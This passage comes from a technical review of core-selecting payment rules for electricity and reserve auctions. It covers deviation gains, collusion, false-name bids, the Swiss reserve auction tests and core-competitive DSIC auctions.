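over all profits uᵢ in the core, where Dᵢ is bidder i's Vickrey payoff and ε is a small positive number. The first term makes the total payment as large as the core allows. The second breaks ties in favour of the payments nearest to VCG, provided that ε is small enough not to affect the total. Karaca and colleagues reach the same payments in two separate steps, as the Vickrey-nearest rule does, and call the result bidder optimal. In the example, the VCG total exceeds 600 by 100, so each winner receives 50 less than under VCG.

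| Rule | Payments to bidders 1 and 2 | Total | Deviation gains | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 100, 400 | 500 | 100, 100 | 200 |
| MPCS | 150, 450 | 600 | 50, 50 | 100 |
| VCG | 200, 500 | 700 | 0, 0 | 0 |

To compute the payments in a large auction, Karaca and colleagues use Day and Raghavan's constraint generation, but when they search for a dissatisfied group, they add each winner's current profit to its bid instead of subtracting it. This makes every winner's bid jump at zero, like a start-up cost, so the search is not a convex problem even when all the original bids are convex.

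### What a generator can gain by misreporting

Karaca and Kamgarpour prove for reverse auctions the two results that Day and Raghavan proved for package auctions. Under any core-selecting rule, a bidder's deviation gain equals its Vickrey payoff minus its profit from truthful bidding (Lemma 2). MPCS has the smallest sum of deviation gains of any core-selecting rule (Theorem 2).

The results carry over to continuous quantities and irregular costs because the earlier proof does not depend on the goods being separate items. The upper limit on the gain from untruthful bidding requires only that a core payment never exceeds the VCG payment for the same bids and that truthful bidding is optimal under VCG. Both hold as long as the operator finds the true minimum cost for whatever bids it receives. The proof does not use marginal costs, so they need not exist or rise with quantity.

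To reach the limit, a generator truncates in reverse, raising its bid for every quantity above zero by one cent less than its Vickrey payoff. In the example, bidder 1 asks for 199.99 instead of 100. The two winning bids then total 599.99, which still beats bidder 3, and bidder 1 earns almost 50 more than it would by bidding truthfully.

However, a market that allows only convex bid functions would reject such a bid, because a fixed charge for any positive quantity works like a start-up cost. The formula is still an upper limit in that market, but a generator may not be able to reach it.

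The result also assumes that the operator can manage if any one bidder drops out. If the grid needs a particular plant, that plant's Vickrey payoff is unbounded, and so is its gain from deviating under pay-as-bid. Karaca and Kamgarpour consider the assumption reasonable for electricity markets.

A further assumption is that a plant has no costs when it sells nothing. If a plant has shut-down costs, the core may be empty. Karaca therefore lets such a plant's profit fall below zero by as much as its shut-down cost.

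### From small gains to an efficient dispatch

Karaca and Kamgarpour discuss efficiency in only one sentence, where they use the claim by Parkes and colleagues to conclude that approximating DSIC also gives "a meaningful method to achieve an approximate efficiency property". The dissertation contains nearly the same sentence. Neither work defines approximate efficiency or bounds the extra cost of the dispatch when generators misreport.

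The 2001 report contains no such limit either. In the 800 MW example, if bidders 1 and 2 both try to collect their whole gain, they ask for almost 200 and almost 500. Their total is nearly 700, so the operator buys from bidder 3 for 600, and the true cost of the power rises from 500 to 600. The loss in this example equals the sum of the deviation gains, but in general, as in package auctions, it can exceed any fixed multiple of that sum.

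### Core payments as competitive prices

Karaca and Kamgarpour's main theorem connects the core with an older standard, competitive equilibrium. Suppose each generator i faces a price function ψᵢ, which gives the amount it would receive for every quantity it might supply. The price functions and a dispatch form a competitive equilibrium if

- each generator's quantity maximises its profit, ψᵢ(x) − cᵢ(x), where cᵢ is its true cost;
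- the dispatch is the cheapest for the operator at these prices, including the second-stage cost.

In a textbook market, ψᵢ is the same price per unit for everyone. Here it can have any shape and can differ between generators. Karaca and Kamgarpour prove that a payment rule is core-selecting if and only if competitive prices of this broader kind support its payments, whatever the true costs.

One direction starts from the given prices. For any group S of generators, the operator could buy the cheapest dispatch that uses only S. At those prices, it would spend at least as much as it does now, and each member of S would make at most its present profit, since its present quantity is already its best choice. The operator's present spending is therefore at most J for S plus the group's present profits, which is the core condition.

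The proof of the other direction starts from core profits and sets each generator's price for any positive quantity to its cost of producing that quantity plus its core profit. The generator then earns the same from every positive quantity, so it is content with the one it has. If the operator could find a cheaper dispatch at these prices, the generators in that dispatch would together block the outcome.

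In the 800 MW example, no single price per MW works. Bidder 2 will sell only at 1 per MW or more, but at that price bidder 3 could earn 200 by selling its 800 MW, which the operator does not want. Separate total prices of 150 for bidder 1's power, 450 for bidder 2's and 600 for bidder 3's do work. The operator spends 600 whether it buys from bidders 1 and 2 or from bidder 3, and nobody wants to buy or sell a different quantity.

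Economists had already proved similar equivalences for house allocation and for auctions of several items. They used linear programming duality, which applies there because the only constraint is that supply equals demand. Karaca and Kamgarpour compare costs directly, so their result also covers second-stage costs and nonlinear constraints.

By the theorem, LMP is a core-selecting rule wherever it is well defined, because its prices then form a competitive equilibrium. This explains why VCG payments are never lower than LMP payments, which Xu and Low had proved for linear network models with a longer argument. Because LMP is core-selecting, the formula for the deviation gain also applies to it, and the sum of the gains is never smaller under LMP than under MPCS.

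The theorem does not cover the usual way of paying generators in markets with start-up costs. Operators there often calculate a price per unit from a simplified, convex version of the problem, then make separate payments, called uplift, to generators that would otherwise lose money. Karaca points out that the actual dispatch need not be the operator's cheapest choice at those prices. Uplift pricing is therefore not core-selecting and is not guaranteed to resist collusion. Some European day-ahead markets do not pay uplift and instead reject an optimal dispatch that would require it.

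However, equivalence to a competitive equilibrium is a weak recommendation on its own. Pay-as-bid is also core-selecting, and its supporting prices are each generator's own costs. A generator that took those prices as given would have no reason to misreport its costs, but its bid determines the prices, so it has good reason not to take them as given.

### Collusion and false names

The practical argument for core payments in these markets is that they limit how much groups of bidders can extract. Karaca and colleagues call a rule coalition-proof if bidders that would lose with honest bids cannot profit by colluding and no bidder can profit by using false names.

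In the 800 MW example, suppose bidder 3 faces only one other company, whose true cost for 800 MW is 700. The company should lose, because bidder 3 offers the same power for 600. Under VCG, however, it can enter under two names, each offering 400 MW for 0. Without either one of these names, the operator would have to buy from bidder 3 for 600, so each name receives 600. The company collects 1,200 for power that costs it 700. Core payments to the two names can total at most 600, the price of bidder 3's offer, so the same trick would lose the company at least 100.

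The same problem arises between separate companies in an example with three kinds of reserve. The operator needs either 100 MW each of types B and C, or 100 MW of type A, which can replace both at once. Five bidders each offer 100 MW. Bidder 1 asks 500 for A, bidders 2 and 3 ask 350 and 400 for B, and bidders 4 and 5 ask 250 and 400 for C.

Bidder 1 should win with its bid of 500, because the cheapest B and C together cost 600. If losing bidders 2 and 4 both cut their bids to zero, they win, and VCG pays them 400 each, for a combined profit of 200. With core payments, they would receive at most bidder 1's 500 in total, so together they would lose at least 100.

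The general proof takes any group K of losers that changes its bids and wins. The core condition limits the group's profit as measured by its new bids. Adding those bids and subtracting the true costs turns this into

true profit of K ≤ J(without K) − true cost of the new dispatch

where the true cost counts K's real costs and the other bidders' bids. Since K would have lost with honest bids, J(without K) was already the lowest cost available, so the right-hand side cannot be positive.

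The protection against false names is weaker than it appears from the definition. As in package auctions, a bidder whose profit from honest bidding is below its Vickrey payoff can still raise its profit, up to that payoff, by splitting its bid among false names.

Suppose bidder 1 in the 800 MW example splits itself into two companies, each asking its true cost of 50 for 200 MW. If any one of the three winners were absent, the operator would have to buy from bidder 3, so each winner has a Vickrey payoff of 100. MPCS divides the available profit of 100 equally among the three. Bidder 1's two companies together earn 66.7, compared with the 50 it earned under one name.

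### When VCG would be safe

Under MPCS, as under the minimum-revenue rule, a bidder gains nothing by misreporting when the VCG payments lie in the core. Karaca and colleagues prove that the payments lie in the core for every set of bidders and every set of bids if and only if J is supermodular, meaning that the amount a bidder saves the operator never increases as more bidders join. This condition mirrors the submodular condition for auctions with one seller.

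For a single kind of supply, rising marginal costs are enough. If each further block of power costs more than the one before, no remaining generator supplies less when another leaves. As more generators leave, the rest move further up their cost curves, so replacing the next one costs more.

Bidder 3 in the 800 MW example breaks the condition, because its first 400 MW costs 600 and the next 400 MW costs nothing. Suppose instead that it offered any quantity at 0.75 per MW, so that 400 MW cost 300. The operator would then buy from bidders 1 and 3, and VCG would pay them 300 and 400. If bidders 1 and 2 both cut their bids to zero, each would receive 300, so bidder 1 would gain nothing and bidder 2 would lose 100.

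With several kinds of supply, convex costs are not enough to guarantee the supermodular property, as the reserve example shows. Karaca and colleagues add a condition on the operator's requirements. Let M(T) be the amount the operator needs from the kinds of supply in a set T. Adding a kind of supply to T must raise M by at least as much as adding it to any subset of T. Requirements of this form define a contra-polymatroid. In the proof, they rewrite the operator's problem as an optimisation over a polymatroid and apply an earlier theorem that gives the supermodular property.

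In the reserve example, the operator needs 100 MW from A and B together and 100 MW from A and C together. The condition would require at least 200 MW from all three, but 100 MW from A alone is enough for the operator. If the operator required 200 MW in total, A could no longer replace both B and C. Bidders 2 and 4 would then win with truthful bids, VCG would pay each of them 400, and no group could offer the operator a better deal.

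The limits on power lines in real networks seldom form a polymatroid, so the operator cannot count on VCG payments lying in the core, even if every generator has convex costs. The payments would also lie in the core if removing any two winners left the operator unable to meet its needs, but no auction rule can ensure that.

### Markets with buyers as well as sellers

Karaca and Kamgarpour extend the model to exchanges by letting quantities be negative, so that a bidder can buy, sell, or do both. VCG does worse there than in a one-sided auction. It can run deficits, and it is never guaranteed to resist collusion, because a buyer and a seller create a gain only together. A trader may therefore add more to a larger group than to a smaller one, so J is supermodular only if no trade ever takes place.

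Core payments always balance the budget, so the operator never runs a deficit. The core condition limits a group's joint profit to the gain from trade that would be lost without the group. If none of the traders took part, the gain would be zero, so their joint profit cannot exceed the whole gain from trade, and the operator keeps the rest.

This works because every group that could object has to include the operator. Much of the literature on exchanges also fixes the operator's profit at zero, which often leaves the core empty. Karaca and Kamgarpour argue that electricity traders cannot deal among themselves, because someone has to keep the network secure. In the 2001 exchange with two sellers and a buyer, MPCS gives the same discounts as the Threshold rule, 18 for each seller and nothing for the buyer.

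LMP usually leaves the operator a surplus when lines are full, because power then costs more at one end of a line than at the other. Markets pay this surplus to the holders of transmission rights, which helps to reward investment in new lines. Karaca and Kamgarpour suggest that an operator using MPCS could set aside the same sum by capping the bidders' total profit. Each dollar the cap takes from the bidders would add a dollar to the sum of their deviation gains, so the operator would have to weigh rewarding investment against encouraging truthful bidding.

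### Different prices for the same power

Under MPCS, bidder 1 receives 150 for 400 MW and bidder 2 receives 450 for the same quantity. Under a uniform price, they would receive equal payments. Karaca and Kamgarpour acknowledge that nonlinear payments would be a large change for some electricity markets, that generators may resent payments that depend on who they are, and that the law may forbid such payments. But uplift payments already differ between generators, so markets with start-up costs have partly given up equal payment.

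They also argue that coalition-proofness discourages generators from entering under several names to exploit the differences. But Bidder 1 gains by splitting itself in two, which suggests that coalition-proofness would not always discourage this.

MPCS gives generators better incentives, but it can cost the operator, and ultimately its customers, more than LMP. It pays generators the most that the core allows, so for the same bids it costs at least as much as LMP. In the example with plants A and B, A is the only winner and MPCS pays it the full VCG amount of 1,500, while LMP would pay A only 500 if it bid truthfully. But under LMP, A has a reason to withhold a unit, which also raises the bill to 1,500 and makes the more expensive plant run. Whether MPCS costs more in practice therefore depends on how generators bid under each rule.

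## What the electricity tests measured, 2017-2026

Most of the Zürich tests do not measure how generators would change their bids under a different payment rule. They take one set of bids, treat the bids as true costs, and calculate what the operator would pay under each rule. The sum of deviation gains follows by subtraction:

sum of deviation gains = total VCG payment − total payment under the rule

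For the same bids, the operator pays a dollar more for every dollar by which a rule lowers the sum of gains. The rules cannot differ in efficiency in these tests, because the same bids lead to the same purchases.

### Networks with and without full lines

Karaca and colleagues used three standard test networks from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), each named for its number of nodes, or buses. They gave each plant a convex cost and used a linear approximation of power flow. In a fourth test, they limited the two lines leaving node 1 of the 14-bus network to 10 MW each. The table gives the operator's total payment in dollars, with the sum of deviation gains in brackets.

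| Network | Pay-as-bid | LMP | MPCS | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 7,642.6 (2,870.8) | 10,105.1 (408.3) | 10,513.4 (0) | 10,513.4 (0) |
| 30-bus | 565.2 (181.2) | 716.9 (29.5) | 746.4 (0) | 746.4 (0) |
| 118-bus | 125,947.8 (43,352.6) | 167,055.8 (2,244.6) | 169,300.4 (0) | 169,300.4 (0) |
| 14-bus, two lines limited | 9,715.2 (1,716.9) | 10,361.0 (1,071.1) | 11,220.1 (212.0) | 11,432.1 (0) |

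In the three original networks, MPCS pays the VCG amounts, and bidders gain nothing by misreporting. The 14-bus and 118-bus networks have no line limits, so power from any plant can replace power from any other. Together with rising marginal costs, this guarantees that the VCG payments are in the core. The 30-bus network has limits, but no line reaches them.

LMP also does well when many plants compete. In the 118-bus network, with 54 bidders and 19 winners, the gains are 1.3% of the operator's bill, compared with about 4% in the two smaller networks. The LMP figures are upper limits, because LMP requires convex bids.

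The line limits push the VCG payments out of the core. MPCS leaves gains of $212, about a fifth of those under LMP and an eighth of those under pay-as-bid. The operator pays $859 (8%) more than under LMP and $1,505 more than under pay-as-bid. Limits of 50 MW on two lines of the 118-bus network have a similar effect.

A four-node network shows why. A customer needs 20 MW and receives it over two lines that carry at most 10 MW each, one from plant 1's node and one from plant 2's. Plant 3 is connected to both of those nodes, and its power divides equally between the two routes. Both lines must run at full capacity, so plants 1 and 2 must always produce equal amounts. They depend on each other in the same way as the two local bidders in the local-global model.

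Plant 3 can supply all 20 MW for $140, while plants 1 and 2 would each need $130 to supply 10 MW. With truthful bids, plant 3 wins and VCG pays it $260. If plants 1 and 2 both bid zero, they win and VCG pays them $140 each, so each makes a $10 profit. The power then costs $260 to produce instead of $140. Under core payments, they would receive $70 each and lose $60 each.

### Where no price per unit works

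Karaca and Kamgarpour also tested a five-node network using the exact alternating-current equations, which are not convex. Plants 1 and 3 are at one node, and plants 2 and 4 are at another. The reported dispatch takes 246 MW from plant 1 and 98.2 MW from plant 2, at a total cost of about $8,100. MPCS pays the VCG amounts, $15,208 in all, so the deviation gains are zero. Under pay-as-bid, the gains would sum to $7,108. Karaca points out that pay-as-bid would cost the operator as much as MPCS if every plant inflated its bid by about 88%. For the 14-bus network with limited lines, the same calculation gives 15%.

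They argue that no price per MW can support this dispatch. Plant 1 would choose to produce 246 MW only at a price of $53.20, its marginal cost at that output. It would then receive $13,087, more than its VCG payment of $12,772. Core payments never exceed VCG payments, so this price cannot be competitive.

The published figures are inconsistent, however. Plant 3 is at the same node as plant 1 and can supply its first MW for about $30, so the operator would save money by buying some power from plant 3 instead. Unless the idle plants have a minimum output that the paper omits, the reported dispatch is not the cheapest. The example therefore does not show that linear prices fail, and its payments are unreliable.

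According to *Zonal vs. Nodal Pricing* (2024), which compares pricing rules for the German day-ahead market, electricity markets satisfy none of the known conditions that guarantee equilibrium prices when preferences are not convex. Operators therefore use approximate rules. *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025) describes convex hull pricing, a common rule in the United States, as the uniform price that minimises producers' lost opportunity costs. A producer's lost opportunity cost is the most it could earn at the announced price, minus what it earns from the output the operator assigns to it. Uplift payments compensate producers for this cost.

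In the earlier 800 MW auction, bidders 1 and 2 ask 100 and 400 for half the power each, and bidder 3 asks 600 for all of it. The convex hull price is 0.75 per MW. At that price, bidder 1 earns 200, and bidder 3 is content to sell nothing because it would only break even. Bidder 2 would lose 100 on its 400 MW, so the operator pays it 100 extra. At any other price, the lost opportunity costs would add up to more than 100. The operator pays 700 in total, but bidder 3 offered the same power for 600, so the payments are outside the core.

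Lost opportunity cost takes the price as given, so it does not measure what a bidder can gain by misreporting. The uplift of 100 covers bidder 2's whole lost opportunity cost. But if bidder 2 asks 499 instead of 400, it still wins, the price stays at 0.75, and the uplift rises to 199. Bidder 2 gains 99, while under MPCS it could gain at most 50.

Recent work on these markets mostly studies how close prices can come to an equilibrium. *Solving Large-Scale Electricity Market Pricing Problems in Polynomial Time* (2023) designs a mechanism based on the idea that near-equilibrium prices exist in large markets because size smooths out non-convex costs. *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* (2025) proves that convex hull prices are more likely to be near an equilibrium as the ratio of convex to non-convex participants grows. In the European auction, it helps if, in every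 hour, the convex bids on both sides can absorb whatever the non-convex bidders buy or sell. *Does Financial Trading Smooth Non-Convex Markets?* (2026) examines whether financial trades can also smooth out non-convexities.

*A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026) reviews comparisons of pricing rules. It cites studies by Stevens and colleagues and by Byers and Hug as suggesting that convex hull pricing does best on welfare, but adds that exact prices remain hard to compute in large markets.

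Plants can still gain from untruthful bids when prices are close to an equilibrium. In the earlier example with plants A and B, the LMP was an exact equilibrium, yet plant A could gain by withholding one MW. A market with many small plants would weaken this incentive because each plant would have less influence on the price. Smoothing out start-up costs alone would not weaken it.

### The Swiss reserve auction

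The most realistic test uses the bids from Switzerland's weekly reserve auction in week 46 of 2014. Bidders made 67 offers: 21 for secondary reserves, 25 for positive tertiary reserves, which add power to the grid, and 21 for negative tertiary reserves, which remove it. The operator bought 409 MW of secondary, 100 MW of positive tertiary and 114 MW of negative tertiary reserves from 28 winners. Because the bids come in fixed blocks and the limit on the risk of a shortage is not linear, Karaca and Kamgarpour could not derive meaningful linear prices for an LMP comparison.

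| Rule | Total payment, francs | Sum of deviation gains, francs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 2.293 million | 236,000 |
| MPCS | 2.437 million | 92,000 |
| VCG | 2.529 million | 0 |

MPCS removes about 61% of the gains that pay-as-bid leaves, and the operator's bill rises by 144,000 francs, or 6%.

The submitted bids are a poor guide to true costs because the real auction paid winners their bids. The true costs and gains are unknown. The 6% increase is also uncertain because bidders might ask for less under MPCS. If they all cut their bids by about 6%, the operator would pay roughly what it paid in 2014. Neither paper estimates how much they would cut.

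The calculation also treats each of the 67 offers as a separate bidder. A company that owns several plants, or offers several kinds of reserve, can change all its bids together. Its gain from doing so may differ from the sum of the gains from changing each bid alone.

The payments took seconds or minutes to compute. With 28 winners, the core has about 268 million inequalities. Solving the operator's problem once takes 8 seconds, so checking them all would take 68 years, but constraint generation needed only four of them. The VCG payments took 581 seconds on a desktop computer, and the core payments took 79 seconds more. In the 118-bus network, checking every group would have taken 66 hours. The VCG payments took 24.8 seconds, and a further 6.6-second search confirmed that no group would object to them. The 14-bus network with limited lines needed four rounds and 8.2 seconds in total.

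### Bidders who learn from week to week

Swiss bidders can learn a good deal about one another's bids because the grid operator, Swissgrid, publishes the accepted bids for primary and secondary reserves, and both accepted and rejected bids for tertiary reserves. A supplier that bids every week can also experiment with its bids.

Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Learning from Partially Observed Data in Repeated Auctions*, simulated such experiments with the same bids from 2014. Six of the largest suppliers of secondary reserves bid in 600 rounds of the auction under pay-as-bid. In each round, each could bid its original amount or raise it by 5, 15, 25, 35 or 45%. An algorithm made each supplier more likely to repeat a mark-up that had earned a high profit. The simulation kept the other bids fixed and again treated the original bids as true costs.

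They compared three algorithms that differ in what a supplier learns after each round, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| What each supplier learns | Average cost, francs | Increase over truthful bidding |
|---|---|---|
| (Truthful bidding) | 2,615,800 | – |
| Only the result of its own bid | 2,652,300 | 1.4% |
| Also, after losing, which higher bids would have lost too | 2,637,400 | 0.8% |
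| What every possible bid would have earned | 2,635,500 | 0.8% |

These costs exceed the 2.293 million francs that the operator paid in the weekly auction, presumably because they include expected later purchases.

This simulation measured efficiency under strategic bidding and found a loss of 20,000 to 37,000 francs a round, with the largest loss when the suppliers knew least. The suppliers may not have reached a Nash equilibrium, since algorithms of this type lead only to a weaker kind of equilibrium. The study did not repeat the Swiss simulation with core payments, so it is still unknown whether the smaller gains under MPCS would have reduced the loss. In this model, a better payment rule could save at most 37,000 francs of real cost a round, about a quarter of the additional 144,000 francs that MPCS would transfer to the suppliers if bids stayed the same.

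### How Switzerland buys reserves now

Switzerland still buys its reserves by auction. Under its *Principles of ancillary services products* (2024), which took effect that November, Swissgrid holds daily tenders for primary reserves, weekly tenders for secondary reserves, and both for tertiary reserves. Bidders may submit as many bids as they like.

Control energy, the power that the operator draws from the reserves, has a separate market. In January 2026, Swissgrid (2026) announced that bidders there would continue to apply a price cap recommended by ElCom, the Swiss electricity regulator, until measures to make the market more attractive take effect. Swissgrid also expects much lower costs if an electricity agreement with the European Union gives it access to the larger European market. Its *Balancing Roadmap* to 2030 notes that the European platforms for this energy still exclude Switzerland.

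A price cap and more competitors can each restrain bidders without a core-selecting rule. A cap limits the price directly, and more competitors would usually lower each supplier's Vickrey payoff. However, a cap does not reduce the incentive to raise a bid that is still below it.

### Markets that have to balance

When buyers bid as well as sellers, a payment rule also has to avoid a deficit. Karaca and Kamgarpour tested a network with three sellers and one buyer. At the efficient trade, the sellers supply 0.58, 0.58 and 4 MW, the buyer takes 5.16 MW, and the gain from trade is $48.3. Karaca also reports the buyer's deviation gain under each rule, and the sellers' gains can be calculated from the totals.

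| Rule | Operator's balance, dollars | Buyer's gain | Sellers' gains together | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 48.3 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 83.1 |
| LMP | 2.8 | 21.7 | 15.9 | 37.6 |
| MPCS | 0 | 14.9 | 19.9 | 34.8 |
| VCG | −34.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MPCS gives the traders the whole $48.3, and the sum of their deviation gains falls to $34.8, exactly the deficit that VCG would run. The improvement over LMP is small because LMP already gives them all but $2.8. Under MPCS, the buyer gains less from misreporting than under LMP, but the sellers together gain more. The studies of exchanges from 2001 to 2009 found that the division of deviation gains can affect efficiency more than their total does, so the slightly smaller sum does not show that MPCS is more efficient here.

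European countries trade day-ahead energy in a joint market, but each buys its own reserves. To exchange reserves, two neighbours have to set aside part of the line between them, which the energy market then cannot use. A central planner could choose these shares, but would need bids, demand and forecasts from every region. Karaca, Delikaraoglou and Kamgarpour (2021), in *A market-based approach for enabling inter-area reserve exchange*, propose an auction instead. Each area states the value to it, positive or negative, of every possible share, and the organiser picks the shares with the highest total value.

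The usual core does not work in this auction. The organiser may not keep or add any money, and areas that dislike the result can make their own arrangement without the organiser. As a result, there may be no division of the total to which no group objects. The proposed payments therefore allow every group to fall short of what it could make alone by some amount ε, and use the smallest ε for which a division exists:

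- the profits of all areas add up to w(N);
- for every smaller group S, the total profit of its members ≥ w(S) − ε.

Game theorists call the divisions that satisfy these conditions the least core.

The test uses assumed valuations for three areas, with a line between each pair. The best choice sets aside 40% of the line between areas 1 and 2 and 20% of the line between areas 1 and 3, for a total value of 1.100. Areas 1 and 2 could make 0.996 without area 3. The VCG profits imply that areas 1 and 3 could make 0.821 together, and areas 2 and 3 could make 0.757. Each area belongs to two of these pairs, so giving every pair at least what it could make alone would take half the sum of the three values, or 1.287. This is more than the 1.100 available, so the core is empty. The smallest workable ε is 0.124.

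| Area | Profit under VCG | Profit under the least-core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.279 | 0.404 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.230 |
| Left with the organiser | 0.373 | 0 |

VCG produces a surplus in this example, though it can run a deficit in others. The least-core rule returns the surplus, so each area earns about 0.125 more than its Vickrey payoff. An area might still gain by misreporting, because the payments under a false bid can also fall below the VCG payments. Karaca and colleagues prove the limit

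deviation gain ≤ largest possible ε + Vickrey payoff − profit from truthful bidding

Across a million random sets of valuations, ε never exceeded 0.159. With that value, no area could gain more than about 0.034. Random draws can miss the worst case, so this limit is only an estimate.

The areas always share exactly w(N), so no rule of this kind can lower the sum of their Vickrey payoffs minus profits. The proposed rule instead aims to minimise the largest of the areas' limits, much as Threshold did in the exchanges of 2001. The paper's formula, however, subtracts the Vickrey payoff from profit, which would minimise the largest excess of profit over the Vickrey payoff. The two versions can give different payments, but they give the same payments in this example because the least core is a single point.

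Groups of areas can still gain by misreporting their values together. If areas 1 and 2 both bid five times their true values, their joint profit rises from 0.622 to 1.679 under VCG, and from 0.872 to 0.996 under the least-core rule. The paper also proves that a group can earn at most the largest possible ε more than it would earn under VCG as a single merged area. In the example, this limit is 1.259 for areas 1 and 2, which is more than the whole value of the exchange, so the theorem does not explain why they gained so little under the least-core rule.

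## Keeping exact truthfulness: known limits on values, or less of the core, 2011-2026

Bidders in a DSIC auction cannot gain by misreporting their values, so the designer does not have to guess how they would respond to small gains from doing so. But no DSIC auction can always choose core payments when bidders may have any values at all. Some designers have therefore kept truthfulness and accepted payments outside the core. Others have considered what the auctioneer knows about the bidders' values before the auction starts.

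### Straying as little as possible from the core

Hafalir and Yektas (2012), in *Core Deviation Minimizing Auctions*, looked for the DSIC auction whose outcomes stray least from the core on average when two local bidders compete with a global bidder. They measured this deviation as the expected surplus that the seller and some of the bidders could share by abandoning the auction's result and trading among themselves. The best auction therefore depends on how likely each value is, and they computed it numerically for a few cases.

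They suggest that a VCG auction with a handicap against the local bidders would come close to the solution. The auction inflates the global bid before comparing it with the sum of the local bids, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Their handicap varies with the bids, but a fixed factor of 1.5 illustrates the effect. Suppose all three bidders in the two-item example bid 10. The local bids total 20, which beats the inflated global bid of 15, and each local bidder pays 15 − 10 = 5. The payments total 10, which matches the global bid, so they are in the core. VCG would have collected nothing.

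The drawback of this improvement is that the wrong side sometimes wins. If the local bidders value their items at 6 each and the global bidder values them at 10, the local total of 12 falls short of 10 × 1.5 = 15, so the global bidder wins. It pays 12 / 1.5 = 8, although selling to the local bidders would have created a value of 12. Hafalir and Yektas found that, on average, the surplus from such deals can be much smaller than under either VCG or core-selecting auctions. Core-selecting auctions also favour the global bidder, because local bidders shade their bids in equilibrium, and the handicap builds a simpler version of that bias into the rules.

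Truthfulness does not protect this auction from collusion. If the two local bidders agree to bid 100 each, they win and pay nothing, as they would under VCG.

### A guaranteed share of core revenue

Websites that sell advertising space face the same problem as sellers of spectrum. A slot on a page can hold either one image ad or k text ads, so the text advertisers are like the local bidders. Goel, Khani and Paes Leme (2015), in *Core-competitive Auctions*, point out that these auctions happen too fast for bidders to reach an equilibrium in each one, which makes truthfulness especially useful. They call a DSIC auction α-core-competitive if its revenue is at least 1/α of the smallest core revenue for all bidder values. VCG is not α-core-competitive for any α, because its revenue can be zero when the smallest core revenue is positive.

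Their auction starts from the most that a single price for text ads could raise. If the text ads' values are v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, this is

Φ = largest value of j × vⱼ, for j from 1 to k

If the best image ad is worth at least Φ × √(ln k), the auction shows it. Otherwise it shows the j most valuable text ads, where j is the largest number for which j × vⱼ is at least the image's value divided by √(ln k). Each winner again pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

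A simpler version leaves out the factor √(ln k). It works well in the two-item example. Φ is 20, so the text ads win, and either would lose if it bid less than 5, so they pay 5 each. But suppose that k text ads are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and an image ad is worth as much as all of them together, about ln k. Then Φ is 1, so the image wins and pays 1, while its core price would be its whole value. The factor raises the image's price but lowers revenue when text ads win.

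With the factor, the paper's formulas give a guarantee of 53% of the smallest core revenue when k is 8 and 35% when k is 1,000. A second auction, which picks the winner partly at random, has a guarantee that shrinks more slowly as k grows, but at these sizes it is about the same, at 50% and 36%. Goel and his co-authors prove that no randomised DSIC auction can do better than a factor of order ln ln k, and that √(ln k) is the best order for auctions without randomness that treat bidders of the same kind alike and never hurt a winner when a loser lowers its bid.

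The guarantee covers only revenue, so the auction can still be very inefficient. Suppose 1,000 text ads worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, or 7.49 in total, compete with an image ad worth 2.7. The auction shows the image and charges 2.63, which is 97% of the smallest core revenue, but it loses 64% of the possible value. The randomised auction sometimes leaves the slot empty. If k is 1,000 and an image worth 3 competes with a single text ad worth 1, this happens 43% of the time.

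Some misallocation is unavoidable if the guarantee is to be this good. Goel and colleagues show that a DSIC auction which sells only to bidders that VCG would also have chosen cannot improve on a factor of order ln k. Markakis and Tsikiridis, in *On Core-selecting and Core-competitive Mechanisms for Binary Single-Parameter Auctions*, designed an auction that reaches this limit and covers far more markets. It requires only that each bidder has a single value, that it either wins or loses, and that the auctioneer can always drop a winner. With n bidders, the steps are as follows:

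1. Find the efficient allocation and the smallest core revenue.
2. Divide that revenue by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n to get a cutoff.
3. Rank the efficient winners by value, and keep the largest number m for which m times the m-th value reaches the cutoff.
4. Charge each remaining winner the lowest bid with which it would still have won.

In the two-item example the cutoff is 10 / (11/6) = 5.45. Bidders 2 and 3 both stay and pay 2.73 each, so the seller gets a little over half of the smallest core revenue. If bidder 3 values its item at only 2, the auction drops bidder 3, because 2 × 2 is below the cutoff. Bidder 2 then pays 8 for one item, and the other goes unsold. The auction can leave items unsold in this way, but any item it sells goes to the bidder who would get it in the efficient allocation.

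The proof of truthfulness relies on the fact that, in these markets, the smallest core revenue never rises when a winner raises its bid. A higher bid therefore cannot raise the cutoff and make the bidder lose. Tsikiridis (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Auction Mechanisms*, describes the auction as the first deterministic core-competitive auction for this class of markets.

Prasad and colleagues object that this line of work gives up efficiency, a main reason for wanting core-selecting auctions. They keep efficiency and look for extra information instead.

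### Charging the weakest type

In the VCG payment Aₙ − Bₙ, Aₙ is the highest total value without bidder n, which amounts to assuming that n might have valued everything at zero. An auctioneer can often rule this out because, for example, it may be sure that an established telephone company values a licence at no less than a certain sum.

Let Wₙ be the lowest total value the auction could produce, given the other bids, if n had any of the values that the auctioneer considers possible. The values that give this minimum are n's weakest type. The weakest-type payment is

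pₙ = Wₙ − Bₙ

Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy because Wₙ depends on the other bids and what the auctioneer knew beforehand, but not on bidder n's own bid. If bidder n is truthful, it earns w(N) − Wₙ, which is never negative as long as its true values are among the possible ones. Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry proposed the idea for auctions in 1998, and Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm gave it this form in 2023.

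This payment is consistent with the uniqueness of VCG, which holds when a bidder may value everything at zero. When a bidder's values have a known floor, even the weakest type makes a profit in VCG, and the auctioneer can take that profit without affecting anyone's incentives. If the possible values form a closed convex set, no efficient DSIC auction can charge any bidder more than this payment without making some truthful bidder lose money.

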